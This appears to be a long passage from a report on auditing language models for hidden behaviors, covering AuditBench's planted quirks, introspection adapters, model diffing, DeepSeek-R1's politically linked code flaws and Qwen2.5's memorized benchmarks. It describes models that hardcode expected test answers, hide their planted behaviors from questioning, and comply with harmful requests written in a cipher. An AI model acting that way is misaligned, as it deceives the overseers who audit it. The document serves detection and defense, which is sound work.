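Sometimes the agents had the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

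The judge's verdicts probably exaggerate the gap, since a feature about programming formats is a much better clue to someone who already knows about the cheating. But the agent still had the real difficulty of forming its own hypothesis, which OpenAI's investigators didn't face because a colleague had already noticed the goblins.

### Training a model to describe its own behavior

If a model's weights contain the information that it flatters people, an operator might be able to train it to report this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this by fine-tuning many copies of one model, each with a different known behavior. They then trained a single LoRA correction, the introspection adapter, to make any copy it was attached to describe its own planted behavior when asked about unusual habits. In a second round of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions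 over invented ones.

The adapter also worked on models it wasn't trained on. An AuditBench investigator using it succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. That lead may not have lasted, because Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained the KTO models and rerun their experiments, and scaffolded text completion now reaches 58.0 percent.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models that answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. A program that summarized the adapter's reports identified the missing refusals at least once for seven of the nine. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so an operator who read them would not learn how to trigger the behavior.

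The method has a serious drawback for someone with a single stolen model, who has no version from before the fault appeared. Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on variants of the original model, then used it to report what later fine-tuning had added. A thief would have to plant known behaviors in copies of the faulty model, train an adapter on those copies, and hope that it also reported the fault they all shared. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors. When the behavior was added after the adapter's training, 22 and 26 percent of answers described it. When it was present from the start, only 8 and 10 percent did. Direct questioning had produced no such answers.

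The correct answers, at 8 percent of the total, would also be hard to distinguish from the invented ones. Shenoy and colleagues write in a summary of the work that on models with no planted behavior, the adapter tends to report behaviors from its own training set, and that this is worst on the original model. The thief's model would be in that position. Building the adapter also takes many models. The one tested on AuditBench drew on about 600 fine-tuned models across six families of behavior.

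A method from July 2026 needs no such collection of models, but it does need the data on which the developer fine-tuned the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, begin by running the model on up to 500 prompts from that dataset and an equal number of neutral ones. At several layers they record the activations at the last token before the answer begins, and take the average difference:

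v = (1/N) Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

Here h(Pᵢ) is the vector of activations for a prompt from the dataset and h(Nᵢ) is the vector for a neutral prompt. The difference v should represent whatever the model learned to do on that dataset. They then train a LoRA correction on general questions such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds. While the model answers, the training keeps its activations pointing partly in the direction of v by adding a penalty:

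max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty is 0.15 at a cosine of 0.05 and zero once the cosine reaches 0.2. Another penalty stops the model from performing the behavior instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their adapter with the introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one control. They asked each model 100 questions, took five answers to each, and counted a hit if any of the five described the target behavior.

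| | Needs the fine-tuning data? | Average hit rate | Answers that invented a behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter | Yes | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Introspection adapter | No | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The introspection adapter's scores varied widely, from 1.00 on a model that inserted French phrases into English answers to 0.00 on one that switched to French entirely. The adapter built from the training data always scored above 0.10. Having the data therefore seems to make the results more reliable, and an investigator who uses it has fewer false leads.

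But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the data, because the two methods differ in almost everything else. The introspection adapter was also sensitive to details unrelated to the data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used different LoRA settings to retrain the model that inserted French phrases, the adapter's score on that behavior dropped from 1.00 to 0.10. Some choices favored the adapter, since three of the behaviors came from the family on which Shenoy and colleagues had trained it. The newer method also uses the model from before fine-tuning to work out how describing a behavior differs from performing it, so its advantage doesn't come from the dataset alone.

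An investigator can also simply read the dataset. In the data that taught the model to switch to French, 150 of the 500 prompts began with the same odd marker and had French answers. Anyone who read the data would find both the behavior and its trigger, whereas the adapter's output identifies only the behavior and often includes a made-up trigger.

Self-reports are more useful when a model learns something broader than its examples. One model was trained only on trivia questions with wrong answers and began to give false answers to direct questions of any kind. An automated judge found that 420 of this model's 500 self-reports described a general tendency to say false things. Across three such models, independent raters upheld only about 30 percent of the reports that the judge had classed as broad. However, the introspection adapter produced no broad reports for the trivia model.

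### How much of this would carry over to a real fault

AuditBench told its investigator that there was something to find, and ruled out refusals, garbled text and ordinary limitations. *Distill to Detect* (2026) later reused the investigator on models with planted preferences for things such as owls or Fanta. That study told the investigator to look for a bias of that type, but it still had to name the exact preference. An operator with a real model may not know whether an odd answer is a fault, a misreading of the chat template or chance.

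Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier. An agent can succeed with one right description and nine wrong ones, without penalty. An operator would have to check all ten before trying to repair anything. Some of the guesses scored as wrong may even be true, because Llama already had quirks that the team did not remove.

The way the team planted the behaviors probably makes them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, and that more diffuse faults could be harder to detect. A habit acquired over months of reinforcement learning, mixed in with everything else the model learned, might not leave such a compact trace. But the benchmark is harder than ordinary debugging in one respect, because every AuditBench model was trained not to admit its behavior, whereas nobody trained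 ChatGPT to hide its references to goblins.

Some misses may also have occurred because the behavior was only weakly planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model did. Seven of the 13 passed. The study's new detection method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven. This is promising, but it cannot be compared with the 58 percent for text completion, because the study left out the models whose behavior was faint.

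A better investigator might do considerably more with the same tools. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, and a more capable model could avoid its typical failures, such as leaving a tool unused or misreading a clue. Scaffolding that simply made it try more prompts raised its success rate by about 17 to 23 points, depending on the tool, so the agent on its own was clearly missing evidence it could have collected. But no tool helped much with the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, and it is hard to say whether the agent missed the evidence or the tools never produced it.

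None of these scores measures whether an investigator can find a fault's origin. An accidental fault found during the project gives some idea of what that takes. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI judge read 11,060 transcripts of investigations, looking for faults that nobody had planted. In about 20 percent of the transcripts, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote a reply from the user, often a reaction to what it had just said. All but five of these 2,240 cases were in KTO models.

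That pattern led the team to check the KTO data. A bug had put a user's message where the assistant's answer belonged in an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs, always in the examples the model was meant to imitate. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of answers with an invented user reply fell from 66.3 percent to 0.6 percent in the worst affected model, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Someone with only one of the faulty models could have seen the invented replies on the first day, but they would have had no sibling models from which to trace the problem to KTO and no training pairs in which to find the bug.

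## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5: outside researchers investigate open-weight models

Outsiders have also studied faults that no researcher had planted, working on released models without the developer's help. A security company reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet or other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Nobody has established the cause, and an attempt to repeat the result failed. University researchers found that the training data for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, probably included the problems from a well-known mathematics test.

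### Less secure code for Tibet

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the code that R1 writes. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan". These phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

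CrowdStrike combined 121 versions of the prompt with all 50 tasks and ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 responses to check the grading model, which identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it works out to 43 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

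CrowdStrike ran the released weights because DeepSeek might have put filters around the model in its app and paid service. When R1 refused a task, it had often already written a detailed plan for it, sometimes after noting that Falun Gong was a sensitive group. It then replied only that it could not help. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals had to come from the weights.

How a company hosts a model can also hide a fault. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics departed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1 stood out clearly, but the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not, so anyone testing only that copy would have missed the tendency.

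The evidence for the refusals is stronger than the evidence for the insecure code. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If Tibet made no difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance in roughly one comparison in 35, and CrowdStrike had 120 prompts to compare with the baseline. However, CrowdStrike reports significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and random gaps would not be concentrated on those three topics. Readers cannot check this pattern, because CrowdStrike gives vulnerability rates for only two of the 121 prompts.

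Tibet may account for only part of the 8.2-point increase. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relayed earlier figures from CrowdStrike, including a rate of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems in general. If both sets of figures come from the same test, mentioning a control system raised the rate by 3.8 points and adding Tibet raised it by another 4.4. The earlier figures also include a much higher rate, 42.1 percent, for a control system run by the Islamic State.

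### Explanations nobody could test

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to explain why the code got worse. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training might have taught R1 negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which might then have made its code worse. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose.

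Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations from a *Washington Post* article. DeepSeek might have intended the flaws as sabotage, or worked harder on code for American customers because it wanted their business. The training data might also have contained much more good code from the United States than from Tibet, in which case the flaws would have no political cause. DeepSeek had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

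DeepSeek's own records could help decide among these explanations. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing the scores of answers that did and did not contain them, and DeepSeek could check in the same way whether any reward favored worse code for certain customers. Outsiders can run a weaker test by giving the same prompts to models from other countries. If an American model also wrote worse code for Tibet, Chinese political training would be a poor explanation. CrowdStrike tested two Western models but published only their rates for prompts without the added phrases.

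The effect itself is also in doubt. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an online post by gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to repeat the result. The attempt closest to the original used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each, which a judge graded from 1 to 5. In another, the judge answered a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. A third tested whether R1 was worse at solving programming problems when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, and a fourth ran 282 samples from a public dataset through a program that scans code for known weaknesses. None showed a noticeable difference.

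This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike. With 100 answers per prompt, the closest attempt would have missed a rise from 19 to 27 percent more often than not. According to the post, CrowdStrike also left out many details of its design, and the people repeating it had no security background. Readers then noticed that the judge had marked 85 percent of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a rise. One reader suspected that the judge was faulty, but read R1's answers and decided that the code really was that bad. The two groups measured ordinary failure rates of 19 and 85 percent for the same model, which suggests that the choice of tasks and grading affects the failure rate far more than any mention of Tibet.

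### Searching for forbidden topics

Refusals are easier to count than security flaws, but an investigator still has to think of topics the model might refuse to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) describes a program that finds these topics automatically. It uses prefilling, which was also available to AuditBench's agents, to start the model's reply as a list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the program takes the first ten entries and discards any that resemble topics it already has.

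A model can invent such a list, so the program checks each entry separately. The model writes six requests about the topic, then responds to them as it normally would. If it refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a possible starting point for the next round.

To measure how much the program misses, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu 3, an open model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the program found 83 percent of the topics. Asking the model for its forbidden topics found 77 percent with fewer prompts, so the program offered little advantage on this model.

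The program did much better on a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from the full R1. Direct questions revealed none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the program found refusals on topics including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and censorship. The original Llama refused none of these, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

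That locates the fault in one stage of the smaller model's training, but doesn't explain how the full R1 acquired the same habit. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 behaved similarly but much less often, so R1's later training may have strengthened the habit. However, the researchers chose these prompts because of how R1 responded to them, so V3 would probably have censored fewer of them even if it censored just as much as R1 overall.

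Rager and colleagues also looked for the mechanism behind the refusals. In 96 percent of its refusals, the smaller R1 skipped its reasoning, opening the reasoning section and closing it at once. An empty reasoning section is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does little to cause refusals by itself. When the team forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

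A search for refusals also misses censorship that takes the form of an answer, because the search program would count propaganda as a normal answer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese and classed 78 percent of R1's answers as propaganda.

Rager and colleagues say their method cannot find the source of a refusal. A developer may have trained it on purpose, or the model may have generalized from examples about something else, and they think telling the two apart would require the training data. The Qwen2.5 investigation made more progress on finding the source, although Alibaba had not released that model's training data either.

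### Finishing a problem from its opening words

Suspicion about Qwen2.5 began when several research groups trained it further by reinforcement learning with random or plainly wrong rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, still went up. The same training did little or nothing for Llama. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped, or it might have seen the problems and their solutions in pretraining.

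To find out, they cut off each problem partway through and had the model continue, always taking the most likely next token. One problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

The team repeated this on six sets of problems. The table shows the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60 percent of the text, produced the rest exactly.

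| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's results give a rough idea of how often a model can guess the wording, but they are an imperfect control because a model with more mathematical training might guess better. The newer problems address this objection, since Qwen did no better than Llama on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. That version appeared after Qwen2.5, so the model cannot have trained on it. The two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, show the same difference between older and newer problems, though each year has only 30.

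The test is more convincing when the model has to supply more of the problem's text. With 80 percent of each AIME 2025 problem visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 and Llama completed three, presumably because the last few words of a problem are often predictable.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 percent of the text, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2 percent. Mathematical skill helps little when part of the question is missing, so these answers are good evidence that Qwen had memorized solutions as well as questions.

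### Why random rewards raised the score

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate long arithmetic problems, which could not have been on the web when Alibaba trained the model. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

The researchers conclude that memorization, rather than mathematical ability, explains the odd gains on MATH-500. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They have no story or proof to work through, and the team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers instead of scoring them 1 or 0. The comparison therefore supports memorization as the explanation but doesn't quite rule out mathematical ability.

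The training algorithm suggests how random rewards could bring memorized text to the surface. To keep each update small, it limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities:

0.8 ≤ p(new) / p(old) ≤ 1.2

Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally within these limits, and on average push it back toward the range if it goes outside them. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one, so these corrections roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the token can cross only the lower limit, and on balance the training makes it more likely. Memorized solutions consist largely of high-probability tokens, so training on random rewards strengthens them.

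Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat template, and the researchers who reported gains measured them from that low score. Much of the apparent improvement therefore only brought the models back to what they could already do without the template.

### What public documents can settle

In the Qwen case, the suspected documents were public, so Wu and colleagues could test whether the model reproduced their exact text and compare the result with similar text published after the model's release. Anyone with the weights could do the same, but the test works only if they already suspect a particular document and the model has memorized it closely. A score near zero, such as Qwen's on MinervaMath, could mean that the problems were not in the training data or that they appeared too rarely for the model to memorize them.

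Wu and colleagues suggest that the problems came from web pages such as GitHub repositories, which often store tests alongside official solutions. Even when the score is high, the completions cannot show which copy Alibaba used or whether anyone there knew it was in the training data.

The people investigating R1 had no comparable text to try. If DeepSeek wrote examples of refusals or approved answers, it did not publish them, and if it used a reward, there may be no text for the model to recite. The best public document they had was the Chinese regulation, which gives DeepSeek a motive for political training but does not describe how DeepSeek trained R1. Showing that R1 can recite Chinese state media would not help much either, because it would not connect the articles to insecure code.

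Researchers who have the post-training data can also trace a behavior to the examples that caused it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated a model that complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers compared the model's activations before and after it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and used the difference to find the pairs responsible. To confirm the cause, they removed those pairs or switched their labels and retrained the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) uses one tool to discover unintended behaviors by running the model and another to trace them to patterns in the training data. An operator with only the weights could use only the first tool.

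### Comparing a model with its public base

Researchers can at least use a published base model to tell whether a fault arose in pretraining or post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models, including a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries and asked the opposite question, so that they would not mistake a habit of choosing the first option for a political preference.

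The Qwen2.5 base model was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. According to Bladon and Bent, the base model was trained mainly on Chinese text, so its near-neutrality makes it unlikely that the chat version simply absorbed the preference from pretraining data.

Their title overstates this result, because post-training uses data too. The comparison identifies the training stage, but not whether the preference came from example answers, a reward or something else. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base model might have a bias that their questions didn't reveal. The pattern across companies is suggestive at best. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their developer's home country, but Qwen2.5 was the only Chinese model to end up clearly favoring China.

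A model released as a base model may also have already been trained on instruction data. The base model for GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that it was trained on instruction data before its release, but they could not check. If they are right, an outsider who trusted the "base" label would attribute these preferences to the wrong stage of training.

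The strongest of these outside investigations, *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), studied how Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, writes as if in distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers gave nine models impossible puzzles and other tasks, repeatedly told the models their answers were wrong, and had another model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70 percent of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

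Base models do not reliably follow a chat format, so the team could not simply repeat the conversations with them. Instead, it cut short 20 of Gemma's distressed replies, paraphrased them to remove Gemma's style, and had base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo continue the text. The three base models behaved similarly. When the cut came before any emotional language, Gemma's chat version expressed high frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for the chat versions of Qwen and Olmo. Post-training had apparently increased these expressions of frustration in Gemma and reduced them in the others. The difference between 2 and 6 percent is small, but the comparison with two other model families makes it more believable.

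Soligo and colleagues then repaired the model without finding out what in Google's post-training had caused the problem. Reassuring prompts helped, but 10.5 percent of replies still scored 5 or higher for frustration. The team collected calm replies that Gemma had written under such prompts, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired 280 of the replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles. Training a LoRA correction on these pairs for one pass cut highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 percent. The repair also worked on other kinds of question and did not lower the model's scores in mathematics or reasoning. It used only the chat model and a second model to grade the replies, so a thief without the base model could have done it. Soligo and colleagues still think Google would do better to change its post-training, because in a more capable model a repair like this might remove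 the expressions of distress and leave their cause in place.

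## Thirty-three fine-tuned models compared with their originals

The researchers who studied Gemma and Qwen2.5 compared what each model wrote with what its public base model wrote. Anyone who has the weights of both models can also subtract one's internal numbers from the other's. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing and call the baseline the reference model. Fine-tuning usually changes most of a model only slightly, so there is much less to search in the differences than in the whole model.

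In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of model diffing on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The method revealed the purpose of most of them. But the reason it worked so well probably doesn't apply to a frontier model, even if the operator has a reference model to compare it with.

### Turning a difference into words

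The team calls its method the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and records their activations halfway through the network, at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, it then averages the difference:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_ft(xᵢ, j) − h_ref(xᵢ, j)]

Here xᵢ is one of the samples, N is 10,000, and h_ft and h_ref are the activation vectors of the fine-tuned model and the reference.

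Using samples unrelated to the fine-tuning helps isolate changes that don't depend on the text. Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, and three samples gave differences of (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0). The changes in the second number depended on the text and canceled out. The first number rose by about the same amount every time, so fine-tuning must have shifted it regardless of the text.

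A real difference δ̄ has a thousand or more numbers, which a person can't interpret directly, so the team reads it in two ways. In the first, called Patchscope, the investigator gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in a pattern ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark, then replaces the activations at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄. The words the model predicts next are a rough translation of the vector. The second, steering, adds a multiple of δ̄ to the activations at every token while the model answers an ordinary request. Too large a multiple produces gibberish, so a program searches for the largest one that keeps the text coherent.

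In one test, the team trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each to teach it false tips about baking cakes. Patchscope translated the difference as "Culinary" with a probability of 52 percent and as the Korean word for "you" with 40 percent. Less probable translations included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the team added the difference and asked the model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

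An investigator who had never seen the documents could tell from this that they were about baking and had a scientific tone. The false tips, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees, are much harder to recover from a handful of words. An AI agent working from these results described the training as technical culinary instruction and scored 3 out of 5.

### How much the difference helped an investigator

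The 33 models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, sports or money. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret. The last was a Qwen2.5 model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

The investigator was an agent based on GPT-5. It received the translated words and two answers to each of 20 prompts, one steered and one unsteered. In some runs it could also send a few prompts of its own. A black-box agent received only the unsteered answers and no information from the activations, but it could send up to 50 prompts. Both agents could question the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Another model graded their descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required identifying the broad training objective, and higher grades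 required details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad objective | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The cat model shows that access to the original model can be more useful than access to the training data. The data contained only numbers, but the agent identified cats without prompting the model.

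Looking inside the model helped far more here than in AuditBench, where the white-box tools had no reference to compare with. The reference may not explain the whole gap, because AuditBench's models had also been trained not to confess and its investigator was a weaker model. When Minder and colleagues switched to a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent given the differences still found the broad objective for 97 percent of models in a single run, while the black-box agent fell to 12 percent. The words were apparently plain enough to interpret with little skill.

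In the main test, the team compared each fine-tuned model with the chat model it started from. An outsider is more likely to have the public base model, so the team repeated the test with the base as the reference for ten of the models that had learned false facts. The difference then included all of the developer's post-training as well as the false facts. The trace of the false facts was fainter, but the agent's grades were about the same. The last, narrow stage of training had masked the much larger one before it, which helps when looking for a late addition to a model but not when looking for a fault that came from the developer's own post-training.

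### What makes the trace disappear

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training documents are about cake, the model can predict them better by always making words about cake more likely, even when the input is about something else. To test this, the team ran each fine-tuned model with its activations along δ̄ replaced by those of the reference, changing nothing else. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. The trace was slightly stronger when the team adjusted all the weights, so it is not specific to LoRA.

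This explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The team mixed unrelated web documents into the 40,000 about each false fact. Adding only 4,000 made the trace much fainter, and with 40,000 added, no agent got an average grade above 2. The mixing also weakened one model's belief in the false facts, but the other models' beliefs weakened less. A fault can therefore survive changes to the training data that remove most of its trace. Similarly, when the team added ordinary conversations to the training of the models that gave bad advice, those models still behaved badly and were harder to diagnose, although the agent with differences still did better than the black-box agent.

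Broad chat training left little or no trace in three small Qwen and Llama models. In general, the differences between the base and chat versions' activations contained no more relevant words than the activations of either version alone. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", in Qwen3 1.7B. The team could not tell whether these phrases meant anything without seeing Alibaba's training data.

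Three models trained by other researchers to interpret medical, food and satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent that only read them still did better than a black-box agent with 50 prompts. This advantage disappeared when the agent could also send five prompts. It could send only text, and it wasted the prompts describing pictures to the models.

The post-training of a frontier model is much more like chat training than like fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cake, because it covers many subjects and has many goals at once. The 91 percent figure therefore overstates the prospects for a frontier model, even if the operator has its base model. Minder and colleagues similarly warn other researchers that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for real ones.

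A newer method recovers some of what mixing hides. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token:

Δ(v) = ℓ_ft(v) − ℓ_ref(v)

At each position in a sample of web text, the researchers list the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which tokens make the list most often. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word would still almost never appear in an answer, but it would make the list at many positions.

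This method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one, and it also improved the agent's grades. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases. Kocher and colleagues also grouped words that tended to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and programming, the two subjects separated into different groups. Another group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. The outputs of a finished model can therefore reveal even the layout of its training data, if there is a reference with the same tokenizer. However, one subject made up a third of even the most diluted data, and a real fault may come from a much smaller share.

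### Subtracting the weights

An operator with a reference can also subtract the weights themselves. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a method of this kind called SVD rank truncation. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks the change in each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W_ft − W_ref = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

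Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations coming into the matrix (v) and adds one pattern to those going out (u). The number σ is its strength, and the strongest piece comes first. Truncation keeps that piece and discards the rest:

W′ = W_ref + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an online post, explains why this might expose a planted behavior. In one AuditBench model, most of the changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so a matrix with strengths of 10, 4 and 2 has a stable rank of (100 + 16 + 4) / 100 = 1.2. A value below 2 means that one piece accounts for most of the total squared strength. The post suggests that this piece holds the planted behavior, while the weaker ones hold the later training not to confess. If so, the truncated model should still have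 the behavior and should describe it when asked. The post acknowledges that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect the two kinds of training to separate this way.

Truncation worked well on the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much. The truncated model replied that it might be too agreeable to users with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different people.

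For each of the 56 models, GPT-5 read the truncated model's answers to 15 such requests and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of the models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent of those trained on demonstrations. The ICML paper reports the same split. The gain from truncation may be modest, since scaffolded text completion had reached 83 to 87 percent on the document-trained models without a reference and with a weaker investigator. The gain may also be limited because truncation at best undoes the training not to confess, and the demonstration-trained models rarely confessed even before that training.

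AuditBench suits this method because each model has one planted behavior and the change is a LoRA correction, which has few pieces to begin with. The post also describes a test on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed preferences of a reward model. One is a preference for decimals, which leads the trained model to write that August has 31.0 days. Keeping one piece revealed none of the 52 preferences. Keeping two or three pieces revealed three preferences, and with three pieces the investigator also began to suspect that a reward model was involved. Full fine-tuning changes the weights differently from LoRA, and the post leaves open whether truncation would work there. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that results on document-trained models often do not carry over to other kinds of models, and that nobody knows which kind best resembles a future frontier model.

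Finding a dominant piece also does not show that it is a fault. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested whether a program could use SVD of the weight changes to tell harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Given one update of each kind, the program would rank the harmful one higher only 57 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead translates the directions of change into words, much as the Activation Difference Lens does with activations. If a hidden trigger makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting words. A reversed version looks for the trigger, which an operator would usually also want to know.

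The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, leaves the weights alone and exaggerates the difference between two models' scores as the text is written. The general form of such a method is:

ℓ′(v) = ℓ_ft(v) + α[ℓ_ft(v) − ℓ_ref(v)]

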